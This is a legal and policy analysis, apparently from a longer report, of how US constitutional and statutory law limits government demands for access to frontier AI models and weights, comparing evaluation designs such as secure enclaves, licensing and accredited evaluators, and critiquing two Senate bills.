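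Informal pressure can violate the Constitution. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that a regulator may not threaten companies to suppress someone else's speech. By analogy, a developer could argue that its consent to a search is invalid if officials threatened to hold up its product. Such a threat would be hard to prove because a phone call leaves no order for a judge to review, and a developer that depends on federal contracts may not want to sue. A president can probably obtain more through such calls than through any power a court would uphold.

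### What a president could compel now

A president who wanted to compel developers today would have the strongest legal case for demanding documents. The government regularly surveys industries for defense purposes. In November 2026, for example, the Commerce Department and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities. Newsroom America lists the announcement among its stories on the Defense Production Act. A similar survey of frontier developers could ask for test results, security measures and computing capacity. It would probably survive a legal challenge if officials tied the questions to national defense and let companies object before penalizing them.

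On-site access is a closer question. The words "premises or property" in Section 705 seem to cover a visit to a data center, and perhaps an inspection of the weights stored there. But the president may inspect only to administer the act, and any visit would still have to satisfy *Barlow's* and *Patel*. A president might win a dispute over one visit to learn whether a developer could supply the military securely, but a permanent program of safety inspections would be much harder to justify under the text.

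Compelled queries have less support, because running new experiments on a company's model goes beyond inspecting what already exists. The president could try to order and pay for testing time under the part of the act on government contracts, which might work for a model the developer already sells.

The Defense Production Act would work less well for obtaining model weights. The Commerce Department's rules let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, and developers of closed models do not sell copies of them. A president could have the rules changed, but a court would then have to decide whether the power to have government orders filled first includes the power to make a company sell something it has never offered anyone. Without clearer language from Congress, it probably does not. The act also contains no general power to keep untested models off the domestic market,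 so a president acting alone could not lawfully require a developer to hand over a model in exchange for permission to release it.

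## Which exchanges of access for a benefit would most likely survive?

An access law is easiest to defend if it asks for little, gives developers something in return and keeps their secrets away from competitors. The cases on pesticides, library books, raisins and building permits suggest eight questions to ask about a proposal:

1. Does the developer get a real benefit that it wouldn't have without granting access?
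2. Does the law set known terms in advance?
3. Is the demand closely connected to the risk and proportionate to it?
4. Is this the least intrusive access that answers the safety question?
5. Must everyone who sees the secret keep it, with penalties for those who don't?
6. Does the law bar reuse of the material for competitors?
7. Can the developer object before it has to pay a fine?
8. Is there a route to payment if the demand turns out to be a taking?

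A law can do badly on one of these questions and still survive. If it requires only confidential test reports, for example, Congress hardly needs to offer a benefit, because the developer loses very little. An agency that ignored an easier method will struggle to explain why its demand was proportionate, even though the fourth question is not itself a constitutional rule.

### What evaluators lose without the weights

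The government's case for weight transfer depends on what evaluators would miss without it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reviews the kinds of access that outside evaluators get or could get. One of its main concerns is false negatives, tests that miss a dangerous ability the model has. A model that fails twenty times to write a working cyberattack may lack the skill, or it may have refused, misunderstood the task or needed better instructions. Evaluators with query access can narrow down the cause by using a version without safeguards and reading the model's written reasoning, but they may still be unsure.

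Deeper access reduces that doubt. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which evaluators got more robust results by examining a model's internal activity than by only sending it queries. Even the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word are useful, because they can show that a dangerous answer was almost as likely as the harmless one it gave. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes that answering high-stakes questions may require access to a model's internals, and notes that developers currently decide who gets it.

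But evaluators can do much of this without taking a copy. A developer can build an interface that lets evaluators read the model's internal activity or train it further while the weights stay on the developer's computers. The evaluators then have to trust that the interface is connected to the real model, which on-site checks could help confirm.

Evaluators still have some reasons to want a copy of the model. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) lists several tests for which many evaluators need direct access to the weights, such as rerunning a test offline to confirm that it gives exactly the same result. Evaluators also want to hide their questions from the developer, which might train its next model on them, perhaps by accident. The paper cites a study that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test material. Secrecy matters even more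 when the questions are classified.

Tests can also be unreliable because evaluators have too little time. According to Charnock and colleagues, two outside evaluators had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The longest evaluations in their classification take more than 20 working days, but the 21 calendar days in Warner's July bill include about 15 working days. If an agency says it needs the weights because earlier tests missed something, a developer will ask whether another two weeks of queries would have found it.

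This evidence is a good reason to go beyond simple queries with the most capable models, but a much weaker reason to routinely collect every model's weights.

### Testing a model without handing it over

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that keeps data encrypted in memory, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, explains that the encryption keys are built into the hardware. Before sending anything, a remote user can check that the enclave is genuine and running the expected software.

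In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported using an enclave to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model. Google and the evaluators first checked the enclave's software. Google then sent in the weights and the evaluators sent in their private questions, both encrypted. The enclave ran the test, released the overall scores and shut down. Neither side saw what the other had sent. Trask and colleagues reported that using the enclave added less than 5 percent to the computing required. The test was a considerable advance on a 2024 trial, which had used only five sample questions and GPT-2, a very old model.

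An enclave would greatly weaken a developer's claim that the government had appropriated its weights. If the enclave ran in the developer's data center, the agency would never hold a usable copy. Even if it ran on a government machine, the agency would have only a file it couldn't open. The developer might reply that the government would still possess the weights in that case, but the developer would struggle to name anything valuable it had lost.

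The enclave in the pilot also ran code only if both sides approved it. A rule like this would stop an agency from using weights it received for a hacking test to study the developer's training methods later. But it would let a developer veto a test it expected to fail, so a statute would need to name someone to settle such disputes quickly.

An enclave's protection fails if the chip maker's secret keys leak or if the chip maker colludes with whoever runs the computer. A developer sending weights to an enclave at the NSA would therefore have to trust the chip maker not to help the government. The pilot also used a small model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that the largest models run across many chips, so a trusted result from one chip may not give auditors enough information. Congress should permit enclaves and fund their development,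 but relying on them for every frontier model would be premature.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a related protocol that produces a signed record linking a particular model, test and result while keeping the weights confidential. An agency could later use this record to check that the developer had released the same model that was tested, without keeping a copy for comparison.

Enclaves also offer a form of verified deletion. The enclave creates a new encryption key when it starts and destroys the key when it stops, so any data left on the machine is unreadable. With an ordinary copy, an official can certify that the agency has erased its files, but the developer has no comparable proof and can't rule out a forgotten backup. The developer and the agency should therefore agree on deletion before the weights leave the developer.

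Having evaluators work at terminals on the developer's site is a simpler option. Charnock and colleagues recommend borrowing safeguards from other industries, such as escorted visits, accounts that expire automatically and logs of every file opened. An evaluator could examine the model's internal activity on a company computer and leave with only her findings. Visits raise the question of physical entry addressed in *Cedar Point*, so a remote connection is legally safer when it works as well.

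### Mandates, with and without payment

A mandate that offers developers nothing in return does worst on the checklist. Suppose Congress ordered developers to send their weights to an agency or pay $1 million a day. A developer would compare itself to Valancourt, the publisher that owed the government free books. The government would answer that requiring a confidential copy is not a taking because competitors learn nothing, and that the Tucker Act provides compensation if a court disagrees. These arguments might well preserve the access, but the Treasury could owe compensation that Congress had not planned for. The fines would also be vulnerable under *Patel* if developers had no chance to object first. The same mandate would be much safer if it covered only existing documents.

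Adding a compensation tribunal, like the arbitration in the pesticide program, would help with the eighth question. A developer would then probably challenge the amount of compensation rather than the access, and a court could increase an award without ending the program.

Paying for an unreasonable search would not make it reasonable. For ordinary confidential tests, the tribunal might cost more to run than it paid out. It would be more useful as a backup for unusual cases, such as when an agency needs to keep a working copy of a model for a year.

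### Licenses to release a model

A license that depends on query or on-site access does well on most of the checklist. The developer gets permission to release its model and keeps the weights, while evaluators look for the dangers that justify banning unlicensed release. Developers would probably challenge the license requirement rather than the testing. They could argue that releasing a model is a right, not a benefit, but this would help them little because query access should pass the *Nollan* and *Dolan* test even if they are correct.

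The argument that the ban is a prior restraint on speech is more serious. Congress could answer it by setting a short deadline for the agency and providing quick review by a judge. If the agency missed the deadline, the developer should be free to release the model, because a shortage of evaluators could otherwise turn a three-week test into an indefinite ban.

If the agency required the weights in exchange for the same license, the developer would have a stronger case, because under *Dolan* the agency would have to show why it needed its own copy. The government's best defense would be to argue that the more lenient test from *Monsanto* applies.

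A law that increased access in stages would be easier to defend. Evaluators would start with queries, and would examine the model's internals on the developer's systems only if the results were worrying. They could get a copy only if a senior official stated in writing which question remained unanswered and why evaluators could not answer it in an enclave. The agency would have to delete the copy by a fixed date.

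Congress could also reduce the information it needs. Musser suggests that regulators set numerical performance standards instead of treating disclosure as the answer to every AI problem. For example, a license might require a model to resist a certain percentage of attempts to obtain instructions for making a virus. To check this, evaluators would need to query the model but wouldn't need its training recipe.

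### Optional schemes

If Congress rewarded access without requiring it, a developer could refuse access and still release its model. That would make a takings claim very hard to win, as drug companies found when they challenged Medicare's drug price negotiation program.

Eligibility for government contracts is the simplest reward, because the government may choose what it buys. A tax break could also work. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) describes a proposal to make a valuable tax benefit for AI data centers depend on meeting efficiency and sustainability standards. Congress could similarly make a tax benefit for developers depend on letting evaluators test their models.

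A liability shield would limit what a developer owes if a tested model later causes harm. In *Duke Power* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld a cap on damages from nuclear accidents, which suggests that Congress has considerable freedom to set such limits. The shield should not protect a developer that hid a known danger from evaluators, since that would reward the companies that cooperated least.

Relief from state law needs more careful drafting. Stan reported that the Senate draft that would let the government block unsafe models would also override state AI laws. If every developer got that relief automatically, the government could not claim to have given it in exchange for access, just as it could not claim to have given Valancourt its copyright in exchange for free books. ARI's blueprint is a more convincing exchange because only developers that comply get the relief, although they might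 not value it much if the states' toughest rules still applied.

The best argument against an optional scheme would be that the developer had no real choice. Losing federal customers alone probably would not prove this. But if the government also pressured private companies to stop using the developer's models, the scheme would begin to resemble a ban on selling them.

The main practical objection is that optional schemes may miss the developers who most need testing. A developer that expects a bad result has good reason to stay out. A small company with few assets may not care much about a liability shield, and one with no federal customers loses nothing by being ineligible for contracts. In a coalition letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) similarly warns that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to." The letter asks for mandatory, independent audits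 and opposes giving up strong state laws for weaker federal standards, so relief from state law, one of the most valuable rewards, may be politically difficult to offer.

This objection is persuasive if the optional scheme is the only law. Congress could answer it by requiring documents and query access from every developer of a highly capable model and offering rewards for deeper access. Developers could then refuse only the deeper tests, and the mandatory part would take too little from them to support a strong takings claim. Evaluators could also query any publicly available model as ordinary customers, though by then a dangerous model would already be in use.

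### Accredited private evaluators

Congress could instead require developers to hire private evaluators accredited by the government, as the FRONTIER Act would for the largest companies. This would keep most secrets out of government files, but it would not avoid the Takings Clause. The union organizers in *Cedar Point* were also private individuals, and California still had to pay for the access it gave them.

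The government could point out that a developer could choose its evaluator, while strawberry growers could not choose their visitors. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act also lets a developer impose security rules that are "narrowly tailored" to protect its secrets. The evaluator must describe in its report any important limits on what it could see. Subcontractors have the same duty of confidentiality, and the reports are exempt from the Freedom of Information Act.

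One weakness is that the Commerce Department and the attorney general may ask for the evaluator's supporting materials, which could include trade secrets. Congress could fix this by barring evaluators from keeping weights or training recipes in those materials.

Developers might also object that Congress had given private companies the power to regulate them. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy program in which a private company did much of the work but a federal agency kept control. The FRONTIER Act is similar in that the evaluators recommend changes while the government issues orders and seeks penalties.

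Letting developers choose their evaluators makes the law easier to defend but could make the evaluations less independent. ARI thinks there is no healthy market for these evaluators yet, so its blueprint starts with government examiners. In the final phase, each developer would choose one private evaluator for each type of risk and the government would assign another. The government's choice might be tougher, but the developer could more easily compare that evaluator to an uninvited visitor.

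### How the designs compare

The table ranks the six designs by the chance that a court would block the access or order a payment Congress had not planned for. The ranking is a judgment based on analogy, and how carefully a design is drafted could move it up or down.

| Litigation risk | Design | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Lowest | Optional scheme with a reward | The developer can refuse and still release its model |
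| 2. Low | License conditioned on query or on-site access | The tests fit the danger and the weights stay put, though the ban on release raises a speech problem |
| 3. Low to moderate | Accredited private evaluators | The developer keeps its weights and sets security rules, but gets little in return for broad access |
| 4. Moderate | Mandate with a compensation tribunal | The government pays for what it takes, but the price and the search remain open to challenge |
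| 5. High | License conditioned on weight transfer | The agency must explain why it needs its own copy |
| 6. Highest | Bare mandate with fines | The developer gets nothing and may face penalties before a judge hears its objection |

The second and third designs have similar chances of surviving. Private evaluators would be the safer choice if a licensing agency could delay releases indefinitely. The ranking of the two mandates assumes that they cover model weights.

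### Applying the checklist to the two Senate bills

Both the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and Warner's July bill would carry much more risk than necessary.

| Question | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Warner's July bill |
|---|---|---|
| **Real benefit** | Permission to release and a test report; little for a model the developer never releases | Security guidance only |
| **Known terms** | Clear computing threshold, but open-ended requests | Clear 21-day deadline, but an uncertain definition of a frontier model |
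| **Connection and proportionality** | Covers large models whether or not they seem dangerous | Aims at dangerous abilities, but demands weights every time |
| **Least intrusive access** | Not required | Not required |
| **Confidentiality with penalties** | No specific rule | Secure environment and limits on publication, but no specific penalties for leaks |
| **No reuse for competitors** | No rule | A competitor could take part in testing |
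| **Way to object** | None before fines begin | The developer can contest registration and has seven days to comply |
| **Route to payment** | None, apart from the Tucker Act | None, apart from the Tucker Act |

The U.S. Senate text of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill covers materials "necessary to carry out the program," but the program's aims are very broad. It would collect data on the likelihood of cyberattacks and loss of control, and also on erosion of "healthy labor markets." A developer could reasonably ask why an agency needs its weights to study unemployment. Congress should limit demands for weights to specific, severe dangers and give the department's work on nationalization to a separate office with no access to the weights.

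The bill should also treat unreleased models separately. Excluding them would leave a gap, because a developer can use a dangerous model internally for months before selling it. But the department could start by asking for documents and query access, and demand deeper access only if the results were alarming or the developer applied to release the model.

The bill already calls for "blind model evaluations" where feasible. Congress could go further and require the department to use an enclave whenever one would work. It should also set a date for deleting weights, because the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and the bill has no rule on what would happen to the copies. Fines should stop accumulating while a judge considers a developer's objection, and the developer should have a clear procedure for claiming payment.

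Warner's bill offers developers less in return. They already get findings from CAISI through voluntary agreements, so the NSA's guidance may not seem like much in exchange for their weights. Congress could add a limited shield from liability for developers that submit a model and act on the guidance.

The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would give companies that voluntarily report AI incidents an exemption from public disclosure and a guarantee that reporting does not waive trade secret protection. Developers that had to hand over their weights would get neither. The bill should extend both protections to them, which would take only a few words, and add criminal penalties for leaks.

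Congress should also change what outsiders can do on the NSA's test-bed. A power company may need to know whether a model could break into its control system, but it can find out by running the model, without inspecting or copying the weights. Limiting private participants to queries, and excluding companies that develop rival models, would remove much of the risk to competition. The NSA would also charge other federal agencies for the cost of using the test-bed, while developers would supply the models for free. Paying for developers' staff and computing time would be a modest correction.

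The definition of a frontier model also needs work. In August, Warner and four other senators criticized the administration's "opaque standards" for judging national security risk (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Warner's own bill has a milder version of the same problem, because it asks a new board to decide which abilities bring a model under the law but does not expressly delay the access duty until the board finishes. A developer could be fined for misjudging a standard that did not yet exist, so the duty should begin only after the board publishes its tests.

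These changes would make a demand for weights a last resort in both bills. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would then resemble the second design in the ranking, while Warner's would be a narrow mandate with some compensation.

### Keeping secrets without promising to keep them forever

Strong confidentiality rules make an access law easier to defend. But if those rules explicitly promise secrecy and a future Congress breaks that promise, the government might have to compensate developers under *Monsanto*.

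Musser suggests that lawmakers could refuse to promise continued secrecy when they make disclosure a condition of a benefit such as a license. He acknowledges that scholars disagree about whether this would be enough, since some regard giving up property rights for a license as an unconstitutional condition. Without a promise of secrecy, a developer would also fear that its secrets might reach competitors, and that risk might lead a court to find the demand less proportionate.

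A better approach is to make different promises for different material. Congress could permanently ban publishing closed weights with little downside, because the government would hardly ever have a good reason to publish them. For test results and safety documents, the promise should have an exception for serious dangers, but the developer should get notice and a chance to go to court before anything is published.

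The promise could also expire. Congress might protect a training method for five years and let the developer apply for an extension if the method still had commercial value. Instructions for misusing a model would need a separate security rule.

Congress should also say that it may change the rules for future submissions. That would warn developers without weakening the terms under which they had already handed over their secrets.

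Deleting a developer's files promptly would prevent many of these disputes. If an agency deletes weights and training files after 60 days, a later Congress cannot publish or share the agency's copies. The agency could still keep its report on the model's dangers, which is what the public is most likely to need.
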